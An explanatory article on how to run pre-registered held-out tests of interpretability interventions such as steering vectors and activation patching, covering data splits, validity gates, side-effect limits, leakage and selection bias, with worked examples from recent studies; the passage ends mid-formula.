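# Pre-registered held-out tests of interpretability interventions: data splits, gates, stop rules and the labelling of null results

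## Activation interventions and what it takes to test one

A pre-registered held-out test of an interpretability intervention checks a claim about the inner workings of a neural network. Researchers alter the network's internal activity in a way that should change its behaviour if the claim is right. They build and tune the alteration on one set of data and write down every choice before scoring it on data they have not used. This guards against trying many versions of an experiment and reporting only the one that worked. When a study finds no effect, or stops before measuring one, readers need to know whether the result counts against the hypothesis or the experiment never tested it. Most of the worked examples are 2026 preprints by one author or a small team, and their findings remain the authors' claims until someone repeats the work.

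Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained networks carry out their computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. An activation intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internal activations while it runs, is one of the main tools for this testing. It tests a mechanistic hypothesis, which is a claim that a named component or direction inside the model produces some behaviour.

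### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

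Each layer takes the vector at a token position, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the vector. This running total is the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, a change that a researcher makes at layer 13 reaches every later layer, though those layers may overwrite it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and repeats the process.

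A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of the field assumes that recognisable features, such as sentiment or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in that space. Braun considers the strong version, that nearly all features are directions, almost certainly false for transformer models, but finds ample evidence that some are. A push along one direction may therefore do nothing because the feature has no single direction, which makes failures harder to interpret.

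### Adding, removing and replacing

The most common intervention adds a steering vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength, which some papers call the dose or coefficient. To get v, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one mean from the other. In one of Braun's datasets, the choice is between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Each training question appears twice, once ending with the letter of the impatient answer and once with the letter of the patient one. The vector for impatience is the mean difference in activations at that letter over 250 questions.

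Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used the same recipe on Llama-3.3-70B. On 100 prompts that mildly conflicted with its trained values, the model sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali computed a vector for this behavior from half of the prompts, at layer 40 of 80, and added it while the model answered the other half. Without the vector, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of the test prompts. At a strength of −12 the rate fell to 0%, and at +12 it rose to 86%. The activations at that layer had a median length of 12.1, so the strongest interventions were about as large as the activations themselves.

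Removing a direction, or ablation, works the other way round:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, and h · v̂ measures how much of h lies along it. Subtracting that part from h leaves an activation with nothing in the chosen direction. Jalal-Kamali did this at all 80 layers, because later layers can add back what was removed earlier. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 test prompts to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead, as a matched random control, left the counts at 19 and 23, though it still changed the wording of most responses.

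In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model continues with "he". If the activation at "king" encodes the gender, overwriting it with the activation from a matching prompt about a woman should make the model continue with "she". Researchers can patch a whole layer, a single neuron, or a subspace chosen by an optimiser.

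### What a researcher can adjust

Each of these recipes also requires a choice of prompts, layer, token position and strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the prompts and tokens that supplied the activations, and steering success changed substantially across three models and four families of tasks. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall, so the choice of prompts matters more in some settings than in others. On token position, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports no substantial difference between steering over the question and response together and steering over the response alone. An intervention that is too weak leaves the behaviour unchanged, and one that is too strong can ruin the text. The same paper found that setting the strength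 separately for each activation improved results in every model.

Measuring the effect involves just as many choices. If the option "expected" was labelled C in the prompts used to build the vector, a multiple-choice test with the same labelling gives the same score for a push towards C as for a push towards "expected". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates the two by relabelling the options, so that "expected" becomes A, while leaving the intervention unchanged. The effect followed the meaning in some combinations of model and task and the old position in others, so the same intervention can look like a success or a failure depending on how the options are labelled.

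Free-text responses need a judge, usually another language model. Jalal-Kamali had a panel of models relabel 216 responses. The panel reproduced 96.3% of the earlier labels with the original instructions, but 86.6% when the instructions left out a field describing what each item was written to probe. Dropping malformed answers can change the mix of prompts behind the average. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked a model for exactly two whole numbers, a wager and a risk rating, and steering often broke the format. In one condition, 106 of 216 responses to prompts from one source were unusable, against 46 of 216 from another.

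Four prompt sets, 32 layers, three token positions and six strengths make 2,304 versions of a single experiment, before counting any choice of outcome measure. The best of 2,304 scores will make the intervention look better than it is, even if all of them are noise.

### Decoding, changing and natural use

Saying that a model "represents" something can mean that a signal can be decoded from its activations, that changing the signal changes the model's behaviour, or that the model normally uses the signal to produce that behaviour. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

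Decoding is the easiest to establish. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on activations and tests it on new examples. Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted clarifying questions with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. But a probe on a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts are plainly more ambiguous than others. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

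People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction inside Gemma 3 4B. A direction they computed from 756 pairs of prompts separated paper from settled outcomes on held-out prompts, but steering along it had little effect on the model's wagers. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs on average whichever way they steered, and the median change was zero. When they tested whether steering changed the model's own classification of cases as paper or settled, the share of "settled" verdicts rose from 14.0% to only 19.8%. That check used a slightly different direction and some faulty prompts, but it leaves open whether the small change in wagers was due to a weak intervention, a weak link between the direction and behaviour, or both.

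*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds the same gap in models that process balanced brackets, where the researcher can compute the relevant variables exactly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports it. A linear readout recovered whether a statement was true with a score of 1.000, yet small pushes along the direction produced no ordered response. However, the unmodified model never answered truthfully in these trials, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

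Natural use is harder still to show, because an intervention can put the model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

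Liu and Chen deliberately built such pathways into four models. On the pronoun task, for the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100% of the optimised interventions' successes came mainly through the planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their detector flagged at most 0.8% of successes. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on one task, but only when they barred the search from the genuine signal. The detector is unreliable when every unit in a pathway stays within its normal range, so the low figures only partly limit how common the problem could be.

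A null result is evidence only about the claim that was tested. For example, the signal may still be decodable even if steering fails.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Trying out layers and strengths to see what happens is exploratory work, and it is a legitimate way to arrive at a hypothesis. Confirmatory work tests a specific prediction that the researcher already holds. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* sets out this distinction for psychology. Using one dataset for both is a problem because a hypothesis chosen to fit the data will fit it, and *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to count this as confirmation. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that hindsight and confirmation bias can lead researchers to present a finding as a prediction without meaning to.

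The modern concern with this problem owes much to Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), who showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data pushes the rate of false positives far above the 5% that psychologists nominally accept. Their remedy was disclosure, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. Pre-registration goes further by requiring a dated plan before the results exist. It spread quickly in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* explains that with pre-registration, readers don't have to take the order of events on trust. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, applies the idea to interpretability, citing Simmons and colleagues for the danger and Nosek and colleagues (2018) for the remedy. Xun archived the thresholds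 for a study of a small transformer, and the exact sentences that each outcome would justify, before the corresponding data existed.

### One study from start to finish

The following study is invented. A researcher suspects that a direction in a model's residual stream makes the model agree with users who state something false. She collects 600 prompts in which a user makes a factual mistake and divides them into a fit split, a selection split and a held-out test set of 200 each. She sets aside 50 more for checks. Before she runs anything, she files a registration, a dated record of her design, predictions and decision rules.

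On the fit split, she computes a steering vector at each of eight layers from the difference between cases where the model agreed with the user and cases where it corrected them. On the selection split, she tries each vector at five strengths. The best of these 40 settings lowers the rate of agreement from 60% to 51%. She then freezes the study by recording the layer, strength, judge and exclusion rule, which no later result may change. Her prediction counts as met only if the rate of agreement falls by at least 8 percentage points, a pass bar that has been in the registration from the start.

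She then runs the gates, which are validity checks that must pass before she may look at the outcome. On the 50 spare prompts, the unmodified model agrees with the mistake often enough that the rate has room to fall. As a positive control, she uses the same code to run a second vector, already known to make the model answer in French. The model answers in French, which shows that her setup can produce and detect an effect.

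She scores the held-out set only after that. The unmodified model agrees with the user on 122 of 200 prompts, and the steered model on 116. Fourteen prompts changed from agreement to correction, and eight changed the other way. Agreement falls by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 7.6, so the whole interval lies below the threshold. She labels the outcome a null result for this vector, at this layer and strength, on prompts of this kind.

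Her study could have ended without a positive result at several earlier points:

| Point | Reason for ending there | Has she seen the held-out outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | No vector separates agreement from correction on new prompts | No |
| Selection | No setting lowers agreement by the registered minimum | No |
| Gates | The French vector does nothing, or the unmodified model rarely agrees with mistakes | No |
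| Held-out scoring | Too many responses fall under the exclusion rule | In part |
| Label | The fall misses the pass bar | Yes |

A test that ends at fitting, selection or the gates is a pre-outcome stop, and its held-out prompts provide no evidence for or against the hypothesis. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an example. The study was designed to test whether a signal that a probe could read in a model's reasoning also controlled the answer. The researchers fixed the intervention's strength on calibration data, which is used to build and tune the intervention. They then ran a pre-specified check, steering at the answer itself towards a different candidate, and none of 400 answers changed. Their plan classified that result as "uninterpretable", and they drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

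## Dividing the data into fit, selection and held-out sets

The researcher in the invented study used one split to fit her vector, another to choose its layer and strength, and a third, the held-out test set, only for the final score. Many papers call the selection split the validation set. She can reuse the fit and selection splits, her calibration data, as often as she likes. If she changes the intervention after seeing the test result, the test prompts become calibration data too, and she needs new prompts for the next test.

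Fitting and selection need separate data because a vector works better on the prompts it was fitted to. If the vector at one layer happens to capture an incidental feature of the fit prompts, such as their length or a recurring name, that layer will look good on those prompts and may do nothing on others. Comparing layers on fresh prompts removes this advantage. The best score in that comparison is still partly due to chance, so the final score has to come from a third set.

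### One vector through three splits

In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) use all three splits to build a steering method called LocUS. For one task, making models produce less toxic text, they set aside half of a 2,546-prompt dataset for testing and divided the rest into 636 prompts for fitting and 637 for validation.

The unmodified model answered the fit prompts, and a classifier labelled each answer as toxic or not. A mean-difference vector was computed from up to 512 toxic answers and an equal number of non-toxic ones. The fit data also determined where to apply the vector. LocUS steers only a few attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To choose them, it takes about 140 words that distinguish the toxic answers from the others, looks up the direction that the model decodes into each word, and measures how well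 those directions can reconstruct each head's output. It keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which selected 42 of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B.

Within each head, LocUS confines the vector to 20 of the word directions. The team also chose that number from the fit data, without using any steering results. They counted how many directions it took to account for a quarter of the variance in the average head, and found between 14 and 25 across twelve combinations of model and task. For some of the toxicity runs, they also removed overly generic words by hand. Hand edits are legitimate at this stage, but nobody can rerun them, so the frozen record has to contain the final word list.

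The only setting left to choose was the strength. The team tried ten values between 0.25 and 4 on the validation prompts, discarded those with excessive side effects, and kept the one that gave the least toxic text, which was 1 for Mistral-7B. They then ran the test prompts at that strength only, and 2.0% of the answers were toxic, compared with 23.7% for the unmodified model.

The paper gives the size of the test half as 1,273 prompts where it describes the data, but as 615 where it describes how the models generated their answers. The reason for the difference is unclear and may be harmless. A registration can prevent this ambiguity by stating how many prompts the researcher will score and her criteria for dropping any.

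### Limits on side effects

Two methods from 2023 remain common baselines. Inference-time intervention trains a probe on every attention head and steers the heads whose probes predict best on examples not used for training. Contrastive activation addition computes a mean-difference vector from questions with two lettered answers and adds it at one layer. Researchers must choose a steering strength for either method. The strength with the largest effect on the target behaviour often damages the rest of the model's output, so current selection procedures limit how much damage is allowed.

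In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compare five steering methods and run the same search for each. They try every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for methods that add a vector, every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model this gives about nine layers and six non-zero strengths, or 54 candidates. They select the candidate with the best validation score, provided that it leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions nearly unchanged.

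They measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the next token:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and steering shifts them to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. Siu and colleagues discard any candidate whose divergence averages more than 0.1 on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

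This limit misses some kinds of damage. The average divergence can stay below the limit even when the output changes completely on a few prompts. The team also measures divergence only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its response, so a vector that spoils later text could still pass.

The limit on side effects strongly affects which intervention the search selects. When Siu and colleagues removed it, steering became more effective on refusal and hallucination, but changes in untargeted behaviours often more than doubled. Two teams with the same prompts and vectors could therefore freeze different interventions if they tolerated different amounts of damage. The limit belongs in the registration alongside the range of layers and strengths.

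Tallini and colleagues set two limits on steering. It may at most double the model's perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles, which they use to measure fluency. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A value of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among ten tokens. The steered model must also keep at least 99% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects.

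Allowing perplexity to double is generous. On deepseek-7b, the selected intervention cut sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right, from 57.0 to 14.9 on a 100-point scale, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4. A stricter limit on perplexity would have ruled out that intervention strength.

Side-effect measures need separate selection and held-out data, because a strength can meet a side-effect limit by luck on the data used to choose it. The LocUS team used 10,000 articles to choose the strength and another 10,000 to report perplexity, and they split the 14,042 MMLU questions in half for the same purpose. On deepseek-7b's sentiment task, the selected strength kept at least 99% of the original MMLU score on the validation half. On the test half, the model scored 0.477 at that strength, just under 99% of the unmodified model's 0.483. The validation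 half could not have shown this shortfall, because every selected strength had to meet the limit there. The team's tables for a 67-billion-parameter model and for vectors fitted on a different corpus use all the MMLU questions, so those scores come partly from questions that helped choose the strength.

### Units of splitting

Prompts often come in families of related items, which a random split ignores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes about 75,000 arithmetic queries built from pairs of numbers, with six wordings for each pair. If a researcher split such queries at random, "13 plus 25" could appear in one wording in the fit set and in another in the test set. A method that had only stored the answer would then do well on data that looks new.

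Researchers can avoid this by keeping whole families together. The benchmark also has a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Its final test set uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training or test data, so a method that succeeds there cannot depend on having seen particular names. Mueller and colleagues keep this test set private. Users find their components on a training split, tune on a validation split and try out ideas on a public test set. They then upload the result for scoring on the private set, so they cannot tune their method to its individual prompts.

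The choice of unit determines what a good score supports:

| Unit kept out of calibration | A good score supports | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | The effect recurs on more prompts of the same kind | Names, wording or answer format that the splits share |
| Entities, such as names | The effect does not depend on particular names | Sentence patterns that the splits share |
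| Templates | The effect does not depend on particular wording | The task or its answer format |
| Tasks or corpora | The intervention carries over to another source of data | A peculiarity of one model |
| Whole models | The mechanism recurs in models of this type | A training recipe that all the models share |

Families of prompts also reduce the amount of evidence in a test set. If a set contains n prompts in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, it carries about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. For example, 200 prompts, 20 from each of ten templates, carry about as much information as 42 independent prompts if the correlation within each template is 0.2. A researcher who ignores the grouping will report an interval that is too narrow, and may call a result a clear null when the data are inconclusive.

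One way to keep families together is to assign each item to a split using a hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this method in a study of whether models reuse the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each item was a multiple-choice question, run with and without a sentence claiming that a domain expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Because the hash depended only on the item's identity, both versions always fell into the same split, whatever the model or random seed.

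Eftekharizadeh names the three sets development, selection and test. The development set was used to build the measurements, and methods that failed there could be redesigned. For example, an early method that looked for a single axis was replaced by one that handled several answer options. The selection set was used to fix the remaining choices, such as where in the model to intervene. The study chose that location by how well activations there encoded the cue, not by how well an intervention worked. Each test set was then analysed once, with metrics, controls and seeds already fixed. The rules did not allow a method that failed at this stage to be replaced.

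A clean split can confirm that an effect recurs, but not what causes it. In Eftekharizadeh's study, the largest effect on test data came from a direction for the cue. A direction that the same procedure produced from scrambled cue labels had 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

Moving to another corpus is a harder test than moving to new prompts. Tallini and colleagues fitted their toxicity intervention on human-written online comments and scored it on the prompts from their main experiment. They still chose the strength on a validation split. Toxicity fell by 85% in Mistral-7B, 75% in Llama-8B and 99% in deepseek-7b, compared with 92%, 85% and 89% for vectors fitted on the original dataset. The change of source therefore weakened the effect in Mistral-7B and Llama-8B but not in deepseek-7b.

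Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, goes further and holds out whole models. The proposal, Predict-Intervene-Validate, has three stages. Researchers first derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism and register it before they generate the test data. They then alter the mechanism directly at a range of strengths, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions, without retuning anything.

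Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The prediction achieved an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 fresh networks, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were positive, and it flagged 92.0% of all positive cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. In the last stage, the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale, with every setting frozen.

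Testing many models is practical when the networks are small. Studies of large language models usually cover only a handful, and three successes in three models are weak evidence about models in general. If only half of all models had the mechanism, three models chosen at random would all have it one time in eight.

A failure on a wider held-out unit, such as a new model, is also harder to interpret. If a vector works on new prompts but fails in a new model, the original claim may hold for the first model but not the second. A study that tests the vector only in a new model cannot distinguish this case from a vector that never worked, so it also needs a test set of new prompts for the first model.

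### Partial leaks

Leakage occurs when information from the test set influences a choice that should have been made before the test set was used. It is often partial and can occur even when every individual split is clean.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge reduce sycophancy. They compared three such "critical" roles with a vector built for that purpose using contrastive activation addition. On average, the roles achieved about 68% of that vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The paper describes 85 to 88% of its test questions as held out from the tuning of steering strengths.

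The overlap arose because the team repeated the split. For each random seed, they set aside 150 questions for tuning and 150 others for testing. But they chose one final strength for each vector, the one that won most often across five tuning seeds, so a question in one seed's test set could have influenced the strength through another seed's tuning set. The team later reconstructed the splits and found 19, 18 and 22 such questions in the three test sets, or 12 to 15% of each set.

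Kelkar and colleagues did not measure how much this affected their results. It could affect them only through the choice among eight non-zero strengths, so the effect is probably small. They could check by rescoring the 131, 132 and 128 questions without overlap. The same practice can do much more harm when a researcher halves one pool of questions afresh for each of five seeds and combines the tuning results. A given test question then has a one in sixteen chance of staying out of the other four tuning halves, so about 94% of the test set would leak into tuning. Setting the test questions aside once, before drawing any seeds, avoids the problem.

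Splitting the questions could not prevent another source of selection in the same study, the choice of which conditions to report. The team ran eleven real conditions on each model but reported seven in the main analysis and moved the other four to an appendix. Two of those four were additional critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, which reduced sycophancy when added in Gemma but only when subtracted in Qwen. Including them would have lowered the Gemma average from 68% to about 59% of the purpose-built vector's effect. The team acknowledges that it narrowed the set after the fact and that this limits its claims about critical roles.

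A different kind of leak can affect tests of written explanations. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any given token. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature, and a scorer then checks the explanation against further examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) audited the data behind four public pipelines, including EleutherAI's delphi tool, and found that the way three of them build their test items can give away the answers.

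In one common test, the scorer sees a short text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation of a feature. The current version of delphi always marks the same position in its negative examples, which gives the scorer a clue unrelated to the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of such features. The site had cut each text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was most active, so the peak fell on the middle token in 91.3% of positive examples. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs.

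Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the tool's code. With the marks in the negative examples at random positions, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly outperformed the language models. Only a few items could have shown the language models using the shortcut, and there was no sign of it in those. But a scorer trained on such data may well learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small one on the stored texts, and it lost 63% of its score on ordinary text cut at random points. A scorer with the same architecture, trained without explanations, reached 83% of the first scorer's result on held-out items, which had the same flaw as the training data. Chen therefore recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

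### Refitted and frozen interventions

For a probe, "held out" means new examples. An intervention has several parts, and a researcher can reuse some of them on new prompts while recomputing the rest.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, separates these parts. The method adds vectors at several sites in a model at once, where a site is a particular layer, component and token position. At site s, the activation becomes

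h′ = h + Σ βᵥuᵥ(x)

Here each uᵥ is a direction and βᵥ its strength, and the sum runs over the directions chosen for that site. A direction can be the same for every prompt x or depend on the prompt. Zhang's procedure is to choose a few sites and directions, fit all the strengths together, and then run the altered model to see how close it comes to the target. One property Zhang proposes to measure is "held-out reuse", the reuse of either the sites or the whole intervention on unseen prompts. These are different tests, because a researcher who reuses only the sites can still fit new strengths to the new prompts.

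Refitting improves the score even when the intervention has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose a researcher fits k strengths by least squares to n prompts, each with one number to match. If the intervention's effects are unrelated to the changes she wants, the fit still removes about k/n of the squared error. With ten strengths and 40 prompts, that is a quarter. On Zhang's main measure, the size of the remaining error relative to the change required, a useless intervention's score would improve from 1 to about 0.87. A penalty on large strengths would reduce this gain.

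Refitting can also reverse the sign of a strength. In Kelkar and colleagues' study, the Scientist vector reduced sycophancy at a strength of +2000 in Gemma and −100 in Qwen. These results count as a success for the hypothesis that the direction affects sycophancy in both models, but the Qwen result contradicts the hypothesis that moving a model towards the role of a scientist makes it less sycophantic. A test that fixed the sign in advance would have exposed this conflict. With refitting, readers can see it only if the paper reports the strengths.

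Refitting therefore changes what both success and failure mean:

| Fixed before the test prompts | Computed on the test prompts | Success supports | Failure counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, directions and strengths | Nothing | This exact intervention works on new prompts | This exact intervention |
| Sites and directions | Strengths | These directions can move the behaviour | These directions at any strength in the search |
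| Sites | Directions and strengths | These sites can affect the behaviour | These sites, as far as the fitting method could find a direction |

Success with a frozen intervention is better evidence than success after refitting, because the frozen intervention has fewer chances to succeed. However, a frozen intervention may fail only because its strength suited the calibration prompts but was too weak for the new ones. A failure after refitting rules out more possibilities, because the researcher tried every strength in the search and none worked. A study that expects a null result can report both versions, as long as the registration names the one that decides the outcome.

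Activation patching takes its values from a second prompt paired with each test item, so the vector differs for every item and the researcher can freeze only the rule that produces it. MIB fixes in advance which second prompt goes with which item. Its users submit the locations in the model and the method for reading them, and the patched values come from the test pairs. A good score shows that the location carries the relevant information, but not that one fixed vector would have the same effect on every prompt.

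Some adaptation is unavoidable when an intervention moves to a new model. Kelkar and colleagues used steering strengths about ten times smaller in Qwen than in Gemma because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layers they steered. A researcher can set aside a few prompts for adjusting the strength in the new model and score the intervention on the others. The adjustment then becomes part of the frozen procedure. Eftekharizadeh's rules do not allow raising the strength on the test items until the text changes, since that would be another search over strengths.

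## Why the best setting on calibration data looks better than it is

The best score from a search is partly luck, and the luck does not carry over to new prompts. This selection bias, also known as the winner's curse, arises even if the researcher runs the search correctly. Its size depends on the number of settings, the noise in each score and how strongly the scores are correlated.

### The best of many noisy scores

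Suppose she tries k settings. Setting i has a true effect μᵢ, and the score she observes is

xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where the error εᵢ is zero on average and has standard deviation σ. For a setting that she picks in advance, the score is right on average. The highest score is too high on average, because a positive error helps a setting to win.

The overstatement is the winner's own error, which cannot exceed the largest of the k errors. Any upper bound on the average largest error is therefore also a bound on the bias. If the errors are normally distributed, then for any positive number t

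exp(t · E[max εᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t · max εᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · εᵢ)] = k · exp(t²σ²/2)

Here E denotes the average over many repetitions of the experiment. The first step holds because the exponential function curves upward, and the second because the largest of k positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max εᵢ] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, so

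bias ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

Now suppose she tries all 140 combinations of 20 layers and 7 strengths on 100 prompts each, and none has any effect, so the true rate of the behaviour is 50% at every setting. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the bound on the bias is 15.7 points. The bias itself is lower, because the largest of 140 independent normal errors averages 2.63 standard errors, or about 13 points. She should expect her best setting to score about 63% on the calibration data and 50% on a fresh test.

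One setting chosen in advance would reach 63% by luck about six times in a thousand. The best of 140 settings would reach it more than half the time, so a significance test that doesn't correct for the search would often give a significant result for a useless intervention.

| Settings tried | Prompts per setting | Correlation between scores | Expected best score when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
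| 1 | 100 | – | 50% |
| 140 | 100 | 0 | 63% |
| 2,304 | 100 | 0 | 67% |
| 140 | 400 | 0 | 57% |
| 140 | 100 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 140 | 100 | 0.9 | 54% |

Scores from a real search are rarely independent, because every setting is tested on the same prompts and neighbouring layers and strengths often have nearly the same effect. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has a part shared by all settings and a part specific to its setting. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it does not affect which setting scores highest, and it averages out to zero. Only the setting-specific parts contribute to the bias, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the bias from 13 points to about 4.

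In practice, neighbouring layers are highly correlated and distant ones less so, so no single value of ρ describes the search. A researcher can estimate the bias directly by repeatedly scrambling the labels used to build her vectors, rerunning the whole search, and recording the best score each time.

In the invented study, the best of 40 settings lowered agreement by 9 points on the selection split but by 3 points on the held-out set. If each selection score was about as noisy as the held-out one, the best of 40 independent settings with no real effect would still have appeared to lower agreement by about 5 points. The smaller held-out effect is therefore no sign that something went wrong with the held-out test. Because of this bias, a researcher who uses the selection score to decide how many test prompts she needs will choose too few, and may get an inconclusive result.

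### Smaller searches

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a search of about the size in the example. For each of five behaviours in three models, they tried 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs. Each validation score came from 50 multiple-choice questions, so its standard error could be as high as 7 points. With a standard error that high, independent errors and no real effect, the best of the 110 scores would be about 18 points too high. The team avoided reporting an inflated score by testing the selected setting on 50 separate questions.

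They also found a way to search less. For each layer, they measured how well the training activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. Steering only at the top layer takes 5 runs and recovered 83%. Under the same assumptions as before, the bias on the selection data would fall from 18 points to about 12 with 15 runs and 8 with 5. The median differences in test accuracy from the full search were 0.02 and 0.04, or one and two questions out of 50, so the test sets are too small to rank the three searches with confidence.

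A shortcut like this helps only if the quantity used for ranking predicts the effect of steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this by using 7,063 prompts to select features whose activity was associated with a model's answers, then measuring the effect of changing those features on 1,755 other prompts. The features had little influence on the answers, as a small change typically had only 3 to 5% of the effect that a linear probe implied. The measured and implied effects both came from the evaluation prompts, so lucky selection cannot explain the gap.

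Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they wrote the rule for choosing this example after seeing the overall results. Like the best setting on calibration data, an example picked from many to illustrate a paper will probably look cleaner than a typical case.

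### A frozen test of steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed a search with a test in which nothing could be changed. Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The search first scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. Raj used the validation prompts to choose the layer, then chose the strength at that layer that gave the largest gain while keeping the loss of capability within a limit.

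The three capability benchmarks were MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Raj repeated the selection with limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering, each limit produced 56 frozen choices.

The gain on the held-out behaviour prompts is

G = d · [B(α\*, ℓ\*) − B(0, ℓ\*)]

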